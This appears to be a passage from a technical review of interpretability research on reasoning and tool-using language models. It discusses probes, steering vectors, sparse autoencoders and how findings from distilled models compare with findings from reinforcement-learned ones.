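The probe predicts better than word counts throughout. Some of this gap must come from the weakness of counting words, because the probe also has a clear advantage in predicting human difficulty, which has nothing to do with the model's abilities. The probe's estimates predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the human ratings did, which is better evidence that the hidden states contain information about the model's own abilities.

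Cheng, Fan and colleagues already have the data for a stricter test, because their four models often differ in whether they need a tool for the same question. The test would use only the questions where just one of the two Qwen models needs a tool. A question's wording and its difficulty for humans are the same for both models, so they can't explain why the labels differ. If each model's hidden states predict its own label better than the other model's hidden states do, the probes are detecting something about the individual model.

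### When two directions are perpendicular

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes how logistic regression tilts a probe's direction away from features that would interfere with its predictions. The direction therefore depends partly on how the hidden states vary, so the near-perpendicular directions may not explain why recognizing the need for a tool doesn't lead to calling one.

This effect can be large. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the weights of 150 probes with a vector almost identical to the difference of means for the same label. The median cosine similarity was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in another. If two directions for one label can differ this much, a low similarity between the directions for need and action is hard to interpret.

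A better comparison weights each direction by how much the hidden states vary along it:

weighted cosine = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores. Suppose hidden states have three independent numbers, the first with a variance of 1 and the others with a variance of 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have an ordinary cosine of 0.10, so they look almost perpendicular. Their weighted cosine is 1/1.09, or 0.92, because both scores depend mostly on the first number.

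*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used this measure to predict how well truthfulness probes would work on new kinds of data. The measure explained 98% of the variation in the probes' AUROC, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extends the finding to more models and concepts.

The weighted cosine for need and action might also be low, but that would explain little. In Qwen3-8B's arithmetic results, needing the calculator and calling it have a correlation of only about 0.22, so accurate probes for the two should give weakly related scores. A low cosine would mostly restate that mismatch in geometric terms.

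The last layer is also an odd place to look for a link between need and action, because the action direction there may represent little more than the marker that opens a call. Need could still affect the decision in the middle layers, where the two directions were more alike in the Qwen models.

### A vector that controls the call

The causal evidence about the call itself is much stronger. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, built pairs of coding prompts that differ by one verb. Qwen3-8B starts a call to a file-writing tool when told to "write" a function and replies in text when told to "discuss" it. They kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect, using 300 to find the mechanism and 200 to test it. The model ran without a reasoning trace, so its first token showed the decision.

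The researchers copied hidden states from the "write" run into the "discuss" run, one layer and position at a time. In early layers, the copy had to be at the verb to cause a call. Later, the effective position moved to the last token of the prompt, and at layer 24 copying that one hidden state produced a call every time. The average difference between the two kinds of prompt at this point is the tool-call vector:

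μ = average of (h for "write" prompts − h for "discuss" prompts)

Adding μ once made the model call the tool on all the "discuss" prompts, and subtracting it stopped all the calls on the "write" prompts. Adding the vector raised the call marker's score from 25.11 to 32.50, close to its usual 32.28 on "write" prompts. This intervention is much milder than the steering by Esakkiraja and colleagues.

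The vector also worked for web search, database queries and email. Once the researchers had adjusted its length, it switched every decision in both directions. In long customer-service conversations with many tools, the unadjusted vector induced calls at 70% of the points where the model would have replied in text and suppressed 37% of the calls it would have made. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of these decisions. Results varied in the six other models the researchers tested, and in Qwen3.5-4B the vector induced only 7.5% of possible calls in such conversations.

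Cheng, Fan and colleagues also changed tool calls by steering along their action direction. This corrected at least 94.5% of the mismatched arithmetic decisions in two models. They acknowledge that their evidence about need is only correlational.

The coding prompts also show that a probe can predict a tool call without detecting the model's decision to make it. A probe distinguished "write" from "discuss" prompts with an AUROC above 0.9 by layer 1. The verb determines the call in these pairs, so the probe was also predicting the call. But the difference along the tool-call vector formed mainly in layers 20 to 23, so the early probe was almost certainly detecting the verb, long before the model had reached a decision.

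### A default that the request suppresses

Gong and colleagues argue that the tendency to call a tool comes from the text around the request, including the tool's description and the instructions for formatting a call, rather than from a verb like "write". They argue that verbs like "discuss" suppress this tendency.

| Request | Calls |
|---|---|
| Coding task with no verb | 32.3% |
| Neutral verb, such as "handle" or "process" | 86.7% |
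| Verb like "discuss" | 0% |
| Verb like "write" | 100% |
| Verb like "write", without the surrounding text | 0% |

The formatting instructions have the largest effect on whether the model calls a tool. With only these instructions, the model almost always called one, even when told to discuss the code. Removing them nearly eliminated tool calls.

The researchers looked for the suppression inside the model by splitting the feed-forward steps of layers 20 to 23 into sparse features. Features that were more active on "discuss" prompts accounted for most of the difference along the tool-call vector. Switching off the five strongest suppressors raised calls on those prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while switching off comparable random features had no such effect. This is good evidence that suppression happens, although the five features explain only part of it.

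Whether suppression is the main effect depends on the baseline. Compared with the neutral verbs "handle" and "process", "write" adds few tool calls and "discuss" removes many. But those neutral verbs already sound like instructions to act. Compared with the task alone, "write" raises the tool-call rate by 68 points and "discuss" lowers it by 32.

Whether a verb leads to a tool call also depends on the available tool. "Review" led to a call 4% of the time when the model had a tool for writing files, but every time when it had one for submitting reviews. The model seems to respond to how well the request fits the tool, not to a fixed list of verbs.

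In these pairs, the coding task and the model's ability to do it stay the same, while the model goes from never calling a tool to always calling one. A default of calling tools, created by the prompt, could therefore also explain why Qwen3-8B used a calculator for so many sums it could do alone. Nobody has tested this on the arithmetic problems, but one could do so by rewording the formatting instructions and checking whether needless calls fall more than necessary ones.

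Testing whether need affects the decision to call a tool would require changing the need signal itself. If adding the need direction in the middle layers makes calls more common, and adding a random vector of the same length doesn't, then the decision is at least sensitive to that signal. Cheng, Fan and colleagues argue that steering along the need direction would not be meaningful, because no output directly shows what the model recognizes, but the output that matters for this test is the tool calls.

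## Whether findings from distilled models hold for reinforcement-learned tool users

The evidence about backtracking and tool calls comes mostly from different models. Much of the work on steering vectors, sparse features and receiver heads used small models distilled from R1. These models were trained to predict every word of R1's traces. If R1 wrote "Wait" before changing its approach, the distilled model was trained to write "Wait" there too, whether or not it could detect the reason for the change.

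In reinforcement learning for tool use, the model writes its own traces and training makes the successful ones more likely, so a phrase like "Wait" persists only if it tends to appear in successful attempts. A model trained this way might use different phrases when it backtracks, or backtrack without any verbal marker.

A tool-using model reads text that it didn't write. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how Search-R1, a model that learned to search through reinforcement learning, reasons, writes a query, reads the results and reasons again until it answers. The model may drop a candidate answer because a retrieved passage contradicts it. A probe for backtracking could then be detecting the contradiction instead of the backtracking.

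The two groups of models also overlap. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) reports that ReTool, which writes and runs code while it reasons, learns to imitate 2,000 annotated solutions before it goes through reinforcement learning. *CoRT* (2025) starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, so its tool user is also a distilled model. Findings about distilled models seem most likely to hold for tool users like this one.

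A few results already extend beyond distilled models. Ward and colleagues induced backtracking in a distilled model using a direction derived from a base model. Cheng and colleagues' confidence steering also worked in RL-trained models with 32 billion parameters, but none of these models, including Ward's, was using tools.

### Steering a base model to reason

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether training teaches a model new reasoning steps or only when to use steps its base model can already perform. They published a substantially revised version at ICML in 2026.

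The researchers first sorted sentences without using behavior labels. They had reasoning models answer 12,102 questions and averaged the hidden states over each of the 430,122 sentences in the traces. They then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that allowed at most three active features per sentence. These SAEs had only 5 to 50 features, compared with 65,536 in the one Galichin and colleagues used, so each feature has to describe a broad type of sentence. A language model named the types from examples.

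To see whether the features depend on chance, the researchers trained one of these SAEs five times with different random seeds. On average, 93.3% of its 15 features had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with about 30% for large SAEs. They ran this test on only one model, which has 7 billion parameters. The paper also reports that features within an SAE had cosine similarities near 1 to one another. If this is true of the SAE they tested, almost any two features would count as a match, and the result would be little evidence that the features are stable. But the matched features had an average similarity of only 0.886, so the reported values near 1 may be a mistake.

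A person labelled the 15 features without seeing the labels a language model had given them, and matched those labels exactly on eight features and partly on six. The person tended to name the subject matter ("Calculate physical properties") where the language model named a reasoning step ("Applying Known Formulas"), so some features may represent topics as much as reasoning steps.

The next stage produced a vector for each category. The base model read a trace by the reasoning model, and the researchers found the places where its top choice for the next token differed from the token in the trace. They trained the vectors to make the base model predict the token in the trace:

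h′ = h + α(h, c) · v_c

Here c is the category that the SAE assigns at that point, v_c is its vector, and α is a strength that a small network computes from the base model's hidden state h.

In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model reads along, and the reasoning model's hidden states determine which vector to add. The measure of success is

gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

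If the base model scores 60%, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 75%, the hybrid has recovered 75% of the gap.

The 2026 version tested nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models are distilled from R1, and four belong to Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), a family trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5 base models. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training. The hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap for the RL-trained models but only about 11% for the distilled ones.

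### What the 76% and the 11% compare

The table shows how much steering each hybrid received on MATH-500 and which category of vector it used most.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Tokens steered | Most used category (share of steered tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distilled | 12.0% | Metacognitive self-prompts (23%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 12.5% | Restating the question (23%) |
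| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 12.9% | Problem restatement (82%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 23.4% | Evaluating expressions (41%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ | 5.9% | Algebraic manipulation steps (36%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ | 4.9% | Substitution and computation (19%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ | 5.9% | Stepwise analysis (29%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ | 12.2% | Performing calculations (37%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 22.7% | Arithmetic computation steps (27%) |

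Backtracking isn't among the three most used categories for any pair. The closest categories are the "metacognitive" ones, which are common for two of the distilled models and QwQ but aren't in the top three for any ORZ model. The high recovery for RL-trained models is therefore stronger evidence about calculation and planning than about backtracking. A rare category could still matter a lot, since one well-timed change of approach can determine the answer.

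The groups differ in more than training method. All the RL-trained models come from one project and one base family, while the distilled group includes a Llama model and a base model specialized in mathematics. The distilled models also learned from a much larger model's traces, which probably moved them further from their base models. The vectors were learned from traces of at most 2,048 tokens. Models that imitate R1 tend to write long traces, so this limit may have removed much of their later checking and backtracking. Comparing the three models built on Qwen2.5-32B (a distilled model, an ORZ model and QwQ) removes at least the differences in size and base model.

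The 2025 version, which had only five pairs, concluded that training mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning it already has, and suggested that this might also be true of distillation. Its distilled pairs averaged 34% recovery on MATH-500, and the two larger ones reached 57% and 58%. The revised method and wider testing lowered the average to 11%, which leaves little support for extending the conclusion to distilled models.

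The best result in 2025 was 91%, for QwQ-32B, which the 2025 version described as trained directly by reinforcement learning. The hybrid used the category vectors and a general vector trained on whole traces. Venhoff and colleagues removed parts of it to see which mattered.

| Steering of Qwen2.5-32B | MATH-500 accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
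| General vector and random directions | 77.2% | 60% |
| General vector and randomly chosen categories | 77.8% | 63% |
| General vector and matching categories | 84.4% | 91% |

The general vector accounts for nearly two-thirds of the improvement, and it contains no information about timing. The evidence for the claim about timing is the 6.6-point difference between the last two rows. That is about 33 problems, so the difference may well be real, but the same base model scored 59.4% on the same benchmark in another pairing. QwQ also affected the choice of tokens in this version, because the hybrid tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which QwQ assigned the highest probability. The 2026 version replaces that search with a small network that sets α.

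One hybrid solution from 2026 looks like verification. The problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when a quadratic stays between −1 and 1. The steered base model writes code, reads an output of 1, writes that this "seems to be an underestimation", and tries other values until it finds the correct answer, 17. The setup has no code interpreter, so the model apparently made up the output too. A tool user would have received the output from a real interpreter, and doubting it would have been a different and perhaps harder task.

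### Vectors trained to reproduce the gains

Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors contain too little information to work across hundreds of problems by promoting particular words. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They froze a model and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, which they added to the hidden states at one layer for every token.

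In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the base model and full reinforcement learning, mostly by making the model more likely to start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points. That is about three-quarters of the vector's gain and more than a third of the gain from full reinforcement learning. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the equivalent word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

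A vector one layer earlier performed better and was harder to reduce to a single word. In the Qwen model, it worked mainly through the last layer's feed-forward step and left attention largely unchanged. It favoured process words (for example, "calculations" over "solution"), line breaks, and the marks that open a comment in Python code.

Sinii and colleagues also moved full sets of vectors between related models. Vectors from the base Llama model gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain that its own vectors gave, but vectors from the instruction-tuned version gave the base model only 28%. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. Since transfer is this uneven even between related models, a direction found in a distilled model may not work in one trained to use tools.

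Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. They trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on hidden states from all the checkpoints and then froze it, because separate SAEs for each checkpoint would have had features that don't correspond. The features that grew most were for arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the boundaries between steps.

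They then steered the base model with those features. When answers had to be in the required format, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the RL-trained model's 17.5%. It changed much less when correct answers counted in any format, so short training had mostly taught the model to format its answers correctly. Another 2,000 training steps improved the reasoning, raising accuracy without the format requirement from 30.0% to 40.8%.

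*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the difference between 76% and 11%. Cai and colleagues trained fixed vectors, one per layer, to make a model imitate a "teacher". When the teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning, the vectors recovered over 85% of its gain on most tasks. The vectors did much worse with other teachers, and some runs collapsed. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the two models' outputs. As that distance grows, the necessary change depends more on the input, and a fixed vector can't adapt.

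By this account, recovery may be low for distilled models just because they are further from their base models, and not because they learned *how* to reason while the RL-trained ones learned *when*. Two of the models that Cai and colleagues trained had been distilled from R1, so reinforcement learning on top of distillation also seems to be a fairly small change. That is mildly encouraging for applying findings about distilled models to systems like CoRT, although CoRT adds more imitation between distillation and reinforcement learning, and Cai and colleagues didn't test agents that act over several turns.

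Two of their other findings affect how to compare models. They trained a sequence of vectors, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and the eighth still reached 62.0% accuracy on a science benchmark, compared with 67.5% for the first. Perpendicular directions in two models can therefore produce much the same behavior. The effective vectors also lay mostly outside the directions along which hidden states vary most. The top tenth of those directions contained only 1–2% of a vector's squared length, compared with 10% for a random vector. Jeong and colleagues build their probes by first keeping only the directions of greatest variation, so a probe built that way could miss much of what reinforcement learning changes.

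### A verification mechanism in an RL-trained model

Unlike these studies, *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) isolates verification, using a task in which checks are easy to recognize. In CountDown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 28 from 20, 14 and 40. Lee, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on this task with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and the right format. The model developed a rigid style, listing one attempt after another and marking each "(this works)" or, for instance, "(not 28)".

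Linear probes predicted the verdict with over 90% accuracy in most layers. The researchers took the hidden state just before the opening bracket, so the next token was the same whatever the verdict. This reduces the risk that the probes only detected the token the model was about to output. But a short program could predict the verdict as well by comparing the result with the target, so evidence about how the model makes that comparison is more valuable.

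Lee and colleagues found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads put at least 10% of their attention on the target number when the model reached a correct result. Switching off all 33 almost always stopped the model from recognizing a correct solution, and it kept trying combinations indefinitely. Switching off just three of them had nearly the same effect. For comparison, they also switched off the same numbers of randomly chosen heads.

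Switching off a head is close to the test suggested earlier for x + 5 = 17, which blocks attention from a check to the original equation, but it is less targeted because it removes everything the head does. The result is still some of the best evidence that a written check can depend on a real comparison, and it comes from an RL-trained model.

The mechanism seems to predate reinforcement learning. When the base model was given examples of the same format, switching off the corresponding group of heads also disrupted verification, but switching off the group of three was less effective. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

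They also tried a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which allows a comparison between the two kinds of training. They had to switch off 351 of its 1,920 attention heads (18%), and the model still usually recovered. It would mark a correct solution as wrong and then write "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." The distilled model apparently has other ways to check its work, or gets a second chance because it has learned to write "Wait". The models also differ in size, so the training method may not be the reason for the difference in results.

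In CountDown, the target is in the prompt, so attention heads can read it from there when the model checks its answer. When a model checks a fact from memory, the context contains no reference answer for them to read. A search agent may be closer to CountDown, since it can compare its answer with a retrieved passage, but nobody seems to have looked for heads that do this in search agents.

### Models that learned to use tools

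No published study appears to examine backtracking or verification in the hidden states of Search-R1, ReTool or a similar model that learned to search or run code through reinforcement learning. The nearest work covers other behaviors or other models. Esakkiraja and colleagues probed general reasoning models for tool calls. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses probes to predict when an agent will need to store or recall information, and compares them with surface text. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) studies a search agent trained by reinforcement learning, but judges the agent's awareness of its progress from what the agent writes.

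In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared ToolRL-Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to call tools through reinforcement learning, with its base model. They used a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. Amplifying one feature reserved for the RL-trained model raised that model's "tool correctness" by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts.

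That measure counts naming any tool listed in the prompt, even the wrong one. The researchers chose features that were more active on tool-use examples than on general text, a kind of comparison that produced many false positives in Ma and colleagues' tests. The strongest features detected the template of a tool call. Passing the base model's hidden states through the crosscoder raised the rate at which the model named a listed tool from 0% to 6.8%, but the model never produced the call format.

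These results are consistent with findings from mathematics, where much of what reinforcement learning adds is format. They don't show how the model decides to call a tool. Shportko and colleagues also scored a single response of up to 200 tokens, so the experiment doesn't cover what happens after a tool returns a result.

The training runs in *Why2Speak* show why comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning need caution. *Why2Speak* also trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether to speak, using one reward for correct decisions and another that added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning. The original model had a macro-F1 score, which weights speaking and staying silent equally, of 0.536, and the trained models scored 0.520 and 0.549. Changing the random seed affected the results more than changing the reward.

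The training algorithm, GRPO, may be part of the reason. It samples a group of attempts at each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model wrongly stays silent in all eight attempts, each scores 0, which equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the prompts where it is confidently wrong.

Training did change what the models wrote. Their stated reason for speaking matched the correct category 37.8% of the time before training, and 42.5% and 47.4% afterwards. Yet in every version, hidden states from before the reasoning had little relation to the reason the model later gave. A study that counted labels in the text would have recorded an improvement in reasoning that did not appear in the models' decisions or the probe results.

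### A proposed transfer test

A direct test would train three models from the same base model on the same questions. The first would imitate a stronger model's traces, the second would learn by reinforcement learning without tools, and the third would learn by reinforcement learning with a calculator. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the training method, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the tool. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) has already trained matched models with and without tools, though on questions about images. In light of *Why2Speak*, each kind of training would need several runs with different seeds.

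The researchers would train a probe for backtracking on the distilled model, freeze it, and apply it to the base model and to every checkpoint of the other models. They should score it by AUROC, which measures how well it ranks examples, because training can shift all the hidden states together. The toy probe from the first section gave checking sentences a probability of 0.88 and other sentences 0.12. If training adds 1 to the first number of every hidden state, these probabilities become 0.98 and 0.50, but the AUROC stays the same because checking sentences still rank above the others.

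Training a new probe for each checkpoint would help explain any failure of the frozen probe. In the table, a probe "works" if it beats the text-only baselines by a margin set in advance.

| Frozen probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The signal still lies at least partly along the old direction |
| Fails | Works | The information is there but in a different form |
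| Fails | Fails | The signal is gone, or no simple probe can find it |

Probes should be tested on a fixed set of traces given to every model, as well as on each model's own traces. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) points out that testing a probe on an agent's own behavior confounds how well the agent represents its situation with which situations it tends to get into. If a model rarely backtracks after training, the probe's score on that model's own traces could be misleadingly low or high.

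When the model calls a tool, the probe and the text baselines should both skip the markers that open and close the call, and the text that the tool returns. Skipping these isn't enough for the probe, because attention will already have carried information from the returned text into later hidden states. Blocking attention to that text would remove this information but leave an unnatural gap in the input.

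Matched pairs offer a cleaner solution. Suppose the problem is x + 5 = 17, the model has proposed 13, and the calculator returns 18 for 13 + 5. The model should change its answer. If the problem is x + 5 = 18 instead, the same proposal, call and output confirm the answer. A probe that detects only the call or its output can't distinguish the two cases. The label should be how often the model actually revises its answer over many continuations, because a text baseline could work out from the numbers whether the model should revise it.

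*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) takes two precautions that are useful for probing agents. It replays the exact tokens of each agent's run, and it checks the method on a feature known to contain the answer.

If the study also covers the need for a tool, the researchers should remeasure it at each checkpoint. In *Tool-to-Self*, the advantage of having tools peaked at 6.4 percentage points during training and then fell to 3.6. At one point, the model trained with tools could solve about 19% of a set of tool-fixable questions without using tools, while the model trained without tools still got them wrong. With labels from the start of training, some of those questions would still be marked as needing a tool long after the model could solve them without one.

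The last step would be to erase the distilled model's backtracking direction from the tool-trained model and plant errors in its traces. If the tool-trained model then catches fewer of these errors than when random directions are erased instead, the two models probably share part of a mechanism, even if the tool-trained one never writes "Wait".
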